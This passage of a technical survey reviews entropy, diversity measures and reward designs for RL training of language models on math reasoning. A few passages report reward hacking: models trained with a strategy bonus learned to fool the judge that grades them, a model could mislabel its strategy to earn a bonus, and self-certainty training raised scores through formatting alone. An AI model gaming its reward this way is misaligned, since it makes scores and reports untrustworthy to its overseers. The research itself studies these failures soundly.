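| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

EP-GRPO scales advantages by entropy and adds a signal for intermediate steps. GTPO here is a method that controls gradients and entropy, unrelated to the GTPO that Hao and colleagues tested. The Clip-Cov figures for the larger model come from a checkpoint saved before training failed.

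Entropy did not predict accuracy well in these runs. GTPO's token entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its final MATH500 accuracy was only 2.8 points below GRPO's on the smaller model and 0.8 points below on the larger one. Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy on the smaller model and the highest accuracy. GTPO's loss of entropy did coincide with the lowest pass@64 and retention at both model sizes.

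Every trained model lost some variety among its strategies, though most lost little. Methods that retained more modes tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods on the smaller model and 1.00 across five on the larger one. These are very small samples, and the two sets contain mostly the same methods. Apart from GTPO, the pass@64 scores at each size lie within 2.4 points of each other, or 12 of the 500 problems. On the smaller model, four of the six methods beat the base model's pass@64 despite losing some variety, so a modest loss doesn't necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

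Yu and colleagues trained each model once, used a single model family, and relied on another model to judge whether the reasoning was valid. They also didn't estimate the entropy of wording within a strategy. The experiments therefore support the distinction between successes and failures and give a first measurement of strategy loss, but they don't show how much of a real model's entropy comes from differences in wording.

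### Measuring entropy only among correct answers

If failures contribute so much entropy, an ordinary entropy bonus may mostly encourage different ways of being wrong. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, make this argument on the grounds that a problem has vastly more wrong solutions than right ones. They propose effective entropy, which leaves out every rollout that the verifier rejects:

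H_eff = −Σ π(y)·log π(y), summed over correct responses y only

The contribution of correct responses to total entropy depends on both their variety and the success rate. With success probability p, it equals p·H(correct) − p·log p, where H(correct) is the entropy among correct responses. In the invented example, it rises from 1.84 to 2.79 nats while total entropy falls from 4.49 to 3.48. However, it reaches 2.79 whether the model keeps two strategies or one, because different wordings of the same strategy can raise it as much as a second strategy does.

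The training method VEPO adds β·H_eff to the GRPO objective. The new term pushes up the probability of each correct rollout y in proportion to −(1 + log π(y)), so less likely solutions receive a larger push. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a weight of 299, and one with 2,000 such tokens has a weight of 599, so the method favours long correct solutions as well as unusual ones.

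Fu and colleagues trained two distilled reasoning models on the DAPO problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem:

| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: pass@32 | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7% | 69.5% | 59.2% | 76.9% |
| VEPO | 50.6% | 71.6% | 61.1% | 78.5% |

VEPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in each of three runs at both model sizes, which is better replication than most studies of entropy provide. VEPO and the ordinary entropy bonus both raised token entropy above GRPO's by a similar amount, but their results differed.

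They also checked whether the extra variety included different strategies. They used 441 MATH500 problems that each 7-billion-parameter model had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, took eight correct solutions per problem from each model, and grouped them by mathematical approach. GRPO's solutions formed 2.31 groups per problem on average, and VEPO's formed 2.68. Because the number of correct solutions was equal, VEPO's higher count can't be explained by it succeeding more often. The comparison gives no evidence about finding solutions to unsolved problems, since both models already solved these fairly often.

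The verifier's mistakes also affect effective entropy. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, VEPO reinforces it, and does so more strongly when the solution is unusual. Fu and colleagues used a stricter verifier for testing than for training, which keeps some of these errors out of the reported scores but not out of training. The strategy count doesn't show how often such errors occur, because it also includes any solution with an accepted final answer.

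### Entropy in connecting words

Some evidence that entropy is a sign of exploration comes from individual words. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that guide or link the steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". It also reports higher entropy where a model checks or corrects itself, and where it produces rare solutions. Based on these findings, the paper's Entropy-Adv method adds an entropy term to the advantage.

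But uncertainty at a connecting word can mean two things. The model may be choosing between different lines of reasoning, or only between "so" and "thus". Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these possibilities with a list of 71 connectives and a set of formatting tokens, which they call the scaffold. All other tokens count as content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at some position, the entropy there is

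H = h(s) + s·H(scaffold) + (1 − s)·H(content)

The three terms of the total entropy are the uncertainty over whether the next token is a scaffold token, which scaffold token it would be, and which content token it would be otherwise. In one constructed example, the content entropy is 0.08 nats at a position between two thoughts and 1.34 nats at a position inside a calculation. The position between thoughts still has the higher total entropy, so a method that selects high-entropy tokens would choose it over the position where the calculation could continue in different ways.

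Papamichalis and Ruane applied the split to 13 models. Among the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the scaffold accounted for 26% to 41% in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, and 19% to 24% in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models reading the same reference solutions. These results qualify the finding that a minority of forking tokens drives most of the learning, because a substantial part of that minority reflects uncertainty over connectives and formatting.

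However, not all of those choices are superficial. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, knowing the connective reduced uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats. A model is likely to continue differently after "wait" than after "so". Excluding connectives from the entropy calculation would therefore leave out some meaningful choices.

Training experiments did not settle which part of entropy to encourage. Papamichalis and Ruane trained half-billion-parameter models and got a pass@8 of 39.6% with no bonus, 43.2% with a bonus for total entropy, and 38.0% with a bonus for content entropy alone. These differences were well within the variation between runs. The models solved only 3% to 9% of problems in one attempt, so most groups had zero advantage. A useful test would need a stronger model or easier problems.

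### Rewarding confidence, or nothing at all

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for low entropy improves its reasoning. The reward is the negative of the average token entropy of a response and uses no correct answers. This result suggests that exploration does not depend simply on high entropy, because rewarding low entropy should otherwise have made the model worse.

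A model can become more accurate by becoming more certain, without discovering anything new. Suppose it answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and gives a single wrong answer the other 40%. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the model more certain and raises the probability of the correct answer to 69%. If the correct answer starts at 30%, the same operation lowers it to 16%. Greater certainty therefore raises average accuracy when the model's most likely answers are mostly right, and lowers it when they are mostly wrong.

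Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found a similar dependence on the model and the data when they trained with random rewards. Each rollout earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its answer. With clipping, this training lowers entropy, much as an explicit reward for confidence would. On past AIME problems, QwQ-32B and a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved steadily in the early epochs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a weaker model, had improved little after 20 epochs.

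Lower entropy can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because scores also rose when entropy did. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on easier problems without clipping, entropy increased and accuracy on MATH500 often improved. With clipping, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. Their analysis of a choice between two tokens suggests why entropy can increase. Random rewards raise the expected entropy if the likelier token has a probability above about 0.82, as it does at most positions in a pretrained model, and lower it if the probability is below that.

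The improvement without clipping is good evidence against the earlier explanation that clipping itself produces the gains by favouring answers the model already knows. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, but this argument is weaker. Under random rewards, the ordinary update averages out to zero over many steps, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate.

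Their explanation compares the advantage that correct rollouts should have received with what they get from random rewards. For a group of G rollouts with n correct ones, the expected loss of advantage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a stronger model loses less when rewards are wrong. This helps explain why strong models train more stably, but not why they improve. Because the rewards ignore correctness, the expected total advantage of the correct rollouts is zero, however many there are. The loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula doesn't by itself predict a smaller loss for strong models than for very weak ones.

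Another possible cause is contamination. A model may have seen the test problems before RLVR, in which case random rewards may only bring back what it memorised. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination alone does not explain the gains, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have seen the same problems but did not make similar gains. The distilled Llama model did make similar gains, but they note that its base model and its teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH500, so contamination may still contribute.

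These gains are also unstable. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in 100 steps of random rewards, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. The experiments show that entropy can move in either direction while a score improves. They are poor evidence about exploration, because a random reward doesn't depend on whether an attempt found something useful.

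### When to stop a run

A run can still be improving when its entropy is low, so stopping it for that reason can be premature. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run that combined two methods for stabilising a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Verma stopped the run at around step 50 because entropy was too low, then resumed it. Validation accuracy rose from 50.8% at step 40 to 58.6% at step 50 and 64.5% at step 60, then levelled off at about 65%.

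Verma uses "productive compression" to describe entropy that falls because the model is settling on correct solutions. In wasted compression, entropy keeps falling after accuracy and pass@k have stopped improving. Both definitions depend on the run's results, so they can't be used to predict from an entropy reading whether a run will keep learning. They do give a workable stopping rule, which is to continue training while validation accuracy is rising and rewards still vary within groups.

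In a second run, which did collapse, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs from about 280 software repositories' issues, rewarding it only when all tests passed. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. Entropy had fallen almost as low, to between 0.05 and 0.08, in the series of runs that included the productive one, so response length was a much clearer sign of the collapse.

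In Yu and colleagues' failed Clip-Cov run, responses became too long instead. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% and did not recover. (The paper's main results list 72.8% rather than 60.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, so the two evaluations apparently differed.) Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The verifier checks only the boxed answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unfinished solutions rather than lost mathematical ability.

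The model didn't recover because, once nearly every rollout failed, most groups had no reward variance and therefore zero advantage. Clip-Cov couldn't help because it only removes tokens from an update, and most of these updates already had no learning signal.

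## How is variety among a model's solutions measured, and can it be rewarded?

Token entropy doesn't distinguish several ideas from several wordings of one idea, so researchers also compare whole rollouts by their meaning, their arithmetic or their answers. Some training methods reward the model for producing rollouts that differ.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

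cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a group of rollouts, researchers average it over all pairs. Suppose three rollouts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The three pairs have similarities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, and the average is 0.79. If the third rollout were a copy of the second, the average would be 0.87.

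Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, call this average "semantic diversity", although a higher value means less diversity. Bai and colleagues use the same measure to compare models and to decide how much noise to add to a model's weights. The two groups used different embedding models, one for general text and one for mathematical papers, so their values aren't comparable. Each solution's single vector also reflects everything in the solution, including the restated problem and the formatting.

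### Operation diversity

Operation diversity, also from Dang and colleagues, is the number of distinct sequences of arithmetic steps in a set of rollouts, divided by the number of rollouts. Differences in wording don't count. If three of five rollouts compute 4 × 6 = 24 and then 24 − 5 = 19, and the other two each use a different sequence, there are three distinct sequences and the value is 3/5.

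The measure suits grade-school problems, where nearly every step is a calculation, but it can't compare two geometric arguments. It counts a sequence as new if it contains a wrong calculation or puts the same independent steps in a different order. The value also depends on the sample size. A model that produces only two distinct sequences scores 0.25 on eight rollouts and 0.02 on 100.

Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K problem from Gemma-2-2B at several points during supervised fine-tuning. The solutions grew more alike in their embeddings, operations and final answers, so the model lost variety before RL began. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint recovered most of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1.

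They also proved that RL can remove variety in a simple model with several equally good actions and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, GRPO ends up choosing a single good action. The expected rise in a good action's logit is proportional to that action's probability, so whichever good action gets ahead by chance keeps increasing its lead.

Later evidence on real models is mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in diversity among RL-trained models, whose pass@5 and pass@10 were mostly higher than before training. But pass@10 is a weak test, since Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one only at tens to hundreds of attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three training routes from one base model. Applying RL directly kept a median of 94% of the base model's semantic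 diversity, while the two routes with supervised training lost more. Lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases, stayed level or rose even where semantic diversity fell.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups rollouts by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' shares of the total probability. For mathematics, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* groups rollouts by final answer. If five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats.

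Grouping solutions by their final answer takes little compute and is unaffected by paraphrasing, but it ignores differences in method. Eight correct solutions that use eight different methods have a semantic entropy of zero, as do eight rollouts that make the same mistake.

The paper also weights each rollout by its probability instead of counting rollouts, which can badly distort the result for long texts. If two rollouts both have an average log-probability of −0.3 nats per token, one with 500 tokens is e³⁰ times as probable as one with 600, so the shorter one's answer gets almost all the weight. Counting rollouts or correcting for length avoids the problem.

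Grouping rollouts by strategy requires a judge, either a person or another language model. Yu and colleagues' effective number of solution modes depends on such a grouping. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) points out that when a method is missing from the finished solutions, the model may never have started it or may have started it and failed to complete it. The paper separates the two cases using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number, because a program can list every valid solution and sort them by their first step.

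### Do the measures detect different strategies?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several diversity measures with human judgement in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or represent it differently, for example with coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two labels per pair. The two labels matched for 91% of the pairs in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting problems, so the human standard is uncertain too.

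To test the measures on more data, the researchers had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. The researchers then took two sets of four solutions to the same problem, one with one more approach than the other, and checked whether each measure ranked the more varied set higher. The measures usually distinguished one approach from two. They were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four, and changing the embedding model didn't help. On single pairs of solutions, cosine distance was the weakest of the three measures tested, and overlap of adjacent words was the best for two of the three models.

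Shared text explains part of this. In the median problem, about 61% of a solution's words overlapped with the other correct solutions. Paraphrase explains another part. Light rewriting, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, left solutions that used the same approach further apart than solutions that used different ones.

Training can make a diversity measure less reliable as an indicator of how much solutions actually vary. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of correct solutions to MATH500 problems. A model trained with R1-Zero-Div, a method for increasing diversity, scored 0.99 on equation diversity, compared with 0.42 for the base model and 0.32 for GRPO. Its lexical diversity was only 0.33, below the base model's 0.48 and GRPO's 0.36. The 0.99 is suspicious because correct solutions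 to the same problem normally share some equations.

Varying the approach across attempts can improve a model's results. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B written plans for solving each problem and kept the number of attempts at 16. When the attempts covered four approaches instead of one, pass@16 rose from 81.7% to 86.2% and majority-vote accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%.

### Training on pass@k

One way to encourage variety without measuring it is to reward a set of attempts for containing at least one success. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

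pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Training on pass@k therefore follows the ordinary gradient for each problem, multiplied by this weight. With k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time.

The ordinary gradient is itself p(1 − p) times the contrast between successes and failures, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows, while GRPO's factor is the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the pass@k weight gives kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), or 11% for k = 8. The table gives the factor in front of the contrast:

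| Success rate | Pass@1 | GRPO | Pass@8 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale. A problem with a 10% success rate gets 0.6 times the factor of one with a 50% rate under GRPO, and 22 times the factor under pass@8.

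To apply this within a group, the trainer can reward each rollout with the probability that a random set of k rollouts containing it includes a success. Correct rollouts get 1. With eight rollouts and k = 4, a wrong rollout gets 0.43 if the group has one success and 0.97 if it has four, so the gap between right and wrong shrinks from 0.57 to 0.03 as the problem gets easier. Dividing these rewards by their standard deviation would cancel the shrinkage and restore GRPO's usual advantage values, so the trainer must skip that step. If all eight rollouts fail, they all get zero, so pass@k training doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

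*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this reward made outputs more varied and thereby improved pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that average pass@1 can instead fall while pass@k rises. This can happen because the reward gives hard problems up to k times the weight, and updates that help hard problems can hurt easier ones.

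Training on pass@k for a single chosen k may not be the best way to improve pass@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes log p, which is equivalent to maximizing a mixture of pass@k objectives for all k, with weights proportional to 1/k. Its factor in the table is 1 − p, so hard problems get the most weight but problems of medium difficulty still count. The method beat direct pass@k training at every k tested, including at pass@16 against a model trained to maximize pass@16.

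*Don't Let Gains FADE* found a matching difference in how much extra attempts help. It fitted the share of failures after k attempts to k^(−b), where a larger b means that extra attempts help more. GRPO lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34, while b was 0.37 after maximum-likelihood training. Doubling the attempts removes about 24% of the remaining failures at b = 0.39 and 21% at b = 0.34.

### Bonuses for different solutions

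A more direct method takes the reward for being correct and adds a bonus for being different. The main objection, which Fu and colleagues raised against entropy bonuses, is that the extra variety may be mostly mistakes. The clearest example is a bonus for rare final answers. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so once the model gives that answer often, the bonus goes only to wrong ones.

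The usual reply is to pay the bonus only to correct rollouts. Lee and colleagues compared two methods that differ on this point. DQO, as they describe it, rewards the whole group for the spread of its embeddings, whether or not the rollouts are correct. DIVER pays only correct rollouts, either for text that overlaps little with the rest of the group or for equations that no other rollout contains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each method. The first two columns give results on OlympiadBench, and the last gives the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to other problems:

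| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 28.4% | 65.1% | 1.71 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 63.0% | 1.69 |
| DIVER, text | 28.8% | 66.5% | 1.61 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 65.2% | 1.75 |

DQO was less accurate than GRPO and DIVER was slightly more accurate, as expected if the objection is right, though the methods also differ in other ways. Neither kept measurably more approaches than GRPO, given the variation between runs. About 81% of the rise in DIVER's text diversity during training came from greater differences in wording among solutions that used the same approach. Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems that every 3-billion-parameter model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the result may not hold for harder problems.

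Adding a variety bonus to the reward also changes which problems the model learns from. Under GRPO, the model normally learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is correct. With a bonus, two correct rollouts might receive rewards of 1.50 and 1.52, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into advantages of −1 and +1. The model then gets full-sized updates based only on style. Restricting the bonus to correct rollouts removes it from problems where every rollout fails, which is where the model most needs to explore.

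### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a larger language model to group the eight rollouts for each problem by strategy. They multiply each rollout's GRPO advantage by

w = 1 / f^α

where f is the size of the rollout's group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Suppose four rollouts correctly use the quadratic formula, one correctly factors the equation, and three fail in three different ways. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.77. With α = 1, the factoring solution keeps 0.77 and the other four successes get 0.19 each. Because the weight multiplies the advantage, a group in which every rollout is correct still contributes nothing.

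They summarized performance by the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to 64, where 1 is perfect. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, here limited to mathematics. The physics problems come from OlympiadBench:

| Model and method | AIME | HLE | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 |
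| Qwen2.5-7B, rare strategies | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | – | 0.190 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | – | 0.201 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-8B, rare strategies | – | 0.217 | 0.365 |

The method scored highest in every column, but its lead over DAPO in physics was tiny. With up to 256 attempts, it scored the same on HLE as Qwen2.5-7B did before RL.

There is less evidence that the trained model uses more strategies. Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted how many of the methods appeared among 32 rollouts. Their model covered more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. They didn't compare its coverage with that of a GRPO-trained model. The count includes only correct rollouts, so a model that succeeds more often also has more chances to show a second method.

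The weights may help simply because they weaken the updates from successful rollouts. In the example, the three failures keep their full advantage of −1.29 while most successes lose three quarters of theirs, so the advantages add up to −2.3 instead of zero. Jin and colleagues found that weakening the updates from successes is enough to keep entropy up, and entropy stayed higher under Hu and colleagues' method than under GRPO. A run that shrank the same number of positive advantages at random would show how much the strategies matter.

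Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a bonus of 1/√n or 1/n to each correct rollout, where n is the number of correct rollouts that a Qwen judge assigned to the same approach. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, counted 1.43 to 1.50 approaches per 16 correct solutions from the resulting models, fewer than the 1.79 for GRPO. The Qwen judge counted 1.66 to 1.79, so the models had apparently learned to write solutions that this judge would classify as different. Yet pass@1 was 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than under GRPO, so a better score after training with a strategy bonus does not prove that the model uses more strategies.

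*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to write code for optimization problems and to declare their strategy at the start. A correct rollout earns a bonus if its strategy is rare in its group. A model could cheat by labelling an ordinary exact solver as a heuristic search. To make this harder, the trainer automatically checks each label against the code. Mislabelled rollouts get no bonus and don't count when it calculates how rare the other strategies are.

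### Semantic and token entropy together

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* introduces SENT, which uses variety among a model's answers to order the training problems instead of rewarding that variety. Before training, the model answers each problem eight times, and the trainer sorts the problems by the semantic entropy of those answers. Training then runs in two stages, from low-entropy problems to high-entropy ones. This order assumes that answers vary more on harder problems. The assumption fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because SENT then treats the problem as easy.

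SENT adds a KL penalty only at low-entropy tokens, where the model puts most of its probability on one choice. Among these tokens, the penalty's coefficient is 2 for those with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage, and 0.5 for the others.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.2%, compared with 38.7% for GRPO. Pass@16 was 68.5%, compared with 60.7%. Most of the gain came from the two AIME sets and AMC 2023, which have only 30 to 40 problems each. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

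The comparison is weaker for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the results look just as good, with an average pass@k of 68.6% against 61.6% for GRPO. GRPO lowered this model's accuracy from 37.8% to 34.9%, so it was easy to beat. The pass@k figures are also noisy. The untrained model's pass@32 on AIME 2025 is lower than its pass@16, which couldn't happen if both were computed from the same attempts.

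### Rewarding agreement instead

Other methods reward rollouts for resembling each other. The simplest version rewards whatever answer the majority of rollouts give. It doesn't need to know the correct answer, so it reinforces a common mistake as readily as a correct solution. In *JURY-RL* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 32.6% on nine benchmarks when trained with this reward and 35.6% when trained with a reward based on correct answers.

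Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, keep the verifier and use agreement to choose among correct rollouts. They suspected that an unusual solution with a correct answer is often flawed. For 126 problems, they compared the correct rollout most similar to the others with the one least similar, without knowing which was which. The reasoning had unresolved errors or gaps in 22% of the most similar rollouts and 35% of the least similar, so unusual solutions were riskier, though most had no such flaws.

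The RoAR method gives each correct rollout a bonus equal to its average similarity to the rest of the group. Half of the similarity score comes from embeddings and half from shared words. In the main run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 55.5%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. Over three runs, the gap shrank to 1.7 points (53.4% against 51.6%), which is within the variation between runs. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points.

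The improvement in reasoning is more convincing. On 100 problems that four trained models had all solved, 18% of RoAR's solutions had unresolved errors, compared with 32% for GRPO and 37% for DRA-GRPO, which gives more weight to rollouts that differ from the rest of their group. It is hard to tell from accuracy whether rewarding agreement or diversity works better, because DRA-GRPO's 54.0%, mostly from published results, is between RoAR's main run and its three-run average. With four attempts per problem, RoAR solved 68.3% of problems, GRPO 66.2% and DRA-GRPO 63.7%.

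Agreement therefore didn't reduce the benefit of a few extra attempts, but any loss of variety would be more likely to appear at 64 or 256 attempts, which the study didn't test. RoAR also relies on embeddings and word overlap, the kinds of measure that Lee and colleagues found unreliable for detecting strategies, so it may favour conventional wording as much as sound methods, just as a diversity bonus can favour unusual wording.

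## What does self-certainty show about exploration?

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution, so it is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each position. It can be computed from a single rollout, unlike a reward for agreement, which requires comparing several. Researchers have used self-certainty to choose among sampled answers and to replace the verifier in training, and Bai and colleagues use it to decide how much noise to add to a model's weights.

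### How it differs from entropy

At one position, if p(v) is the probability of token v and the vocabulary has V tokens, the divergence is

KL(U ‖ p) = Σᵥ (1/V) · log((1/V) / p(v)) = −log V − (1/V) · Σᵥ log p(v)

It is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it has no upper limit. Entropy depends on the divergence in the other direction:

H(p) = log V − KL(p ‖ U)

Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so tokens that the model almost never picks contribute little. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so unlikely tokens dominate the sum.

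A three-token distribution with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.36 nats and a self-certainty of 1.27. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, entropy falls only slightly, to 0.33, but self-certainty more than doubles, to 2.77, because the rarest token has become 100 times less likely.

The effect is much stronger in a language model, whose vocabulary often has 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given position. Suppose two tokens, A and B, each begin a different solution strategy and have a probability of almost 0.5, while the other 99,998 tokens share one millionth:

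| What training does | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.69 | 13.8 |
| Moves probability from B to A until A has 0.999 | 0.01 | 13.8 |
| Keeps A and B equal, makes every other token half as likely | 0.69 | 14.5 |
| Raises only A's logit until A has 0.999 | 0.01 | 20.0 |

When the probability of strategy B falls to nearly zero, self-certainty can rise by 6.2 if the irrelevant tokens also become less likely, or show no visible change if they don't. It can also rise while both strategies remain equally likely. Self-certainty is therefore a poor direct measure of whether the model is still likely to sample either strategy.

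Self-certainty values from different models aren't comparable either. Some implementations leave out the constant −log V, which raises the value by 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. The constant doesn't affect the ranking of answers from one model, and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty as a way to pick the best of N answers without a reward model. They sampled 64 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a recent set of mathematics problems, and compared several confidence measures by using each to pick the highest-scoring answer. Only self-certainty kept improving in accuracy as N rose to 32 and 64. The other measures, including entropy, levelled off or declined after 16.

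On harder problems from the MATH dataset, correct answers had higher average self-certainty than wrong ones. Perplexity separated them poorly and gave better scores to responses that never reached an answer. Self-certainty was nearly unrelated to response length, while the other measures gave better scores to longer responses.

Self-certainty is a real but modest signal of correctness. With 64 samples per problem on MATH, the most certain response was correct 56.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a single sample and 63.4% for a majority vote. Giving more certain responses more weight in the vote raised accuracy to 64.1%, so self-certainty added little to majority voting. Choosing the final answer with the highest average self-certainty did much worse, at 32.9%, and its accuracy fell with more samples. A wrong answer that appears only once can have the highest average if that one response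 is overconfident.

These tests compare answers from one unchanging model. They don't show that a model's answers improve when training pushes self-certainty up.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

*Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which keeps GRPO but uses each rollout's self-certainty as its reward. Because these scores almost never tie, Intuitor has practically no zero-advantage groups. Even when every rollout in a group is wrong, the advantages are full-sized, and the largest goes to the rollout with the highest self-certainty.

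After one epoch of Intuitor training on 7,500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% that GRPO reached using the correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, Intuitor scored 15.3% and GRPO 8.5%, although neither method trained the model on code. With 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the two methods scored within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench.

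Within ten steps, Intuitor's accuracy on MATH500 had risen to 61.8%, slightly above its final score, while GRPO's was 59.6% and still improving. Such a fast gain suggests that the model was learning to present its answers properly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found direct evidence for this in the same model. Before training, it gave 291 correct answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps it gave 289 correct answers, and only one was in the wrong format. The score had therefore risen without any increase in the number of problems solved. By step 40, correct answers had dropped to 261. (The paper's text puts this figure at 235, which its own breakdown shows to be the number of wrong answers.)

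They trained four other models with the same reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH500:

| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
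| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

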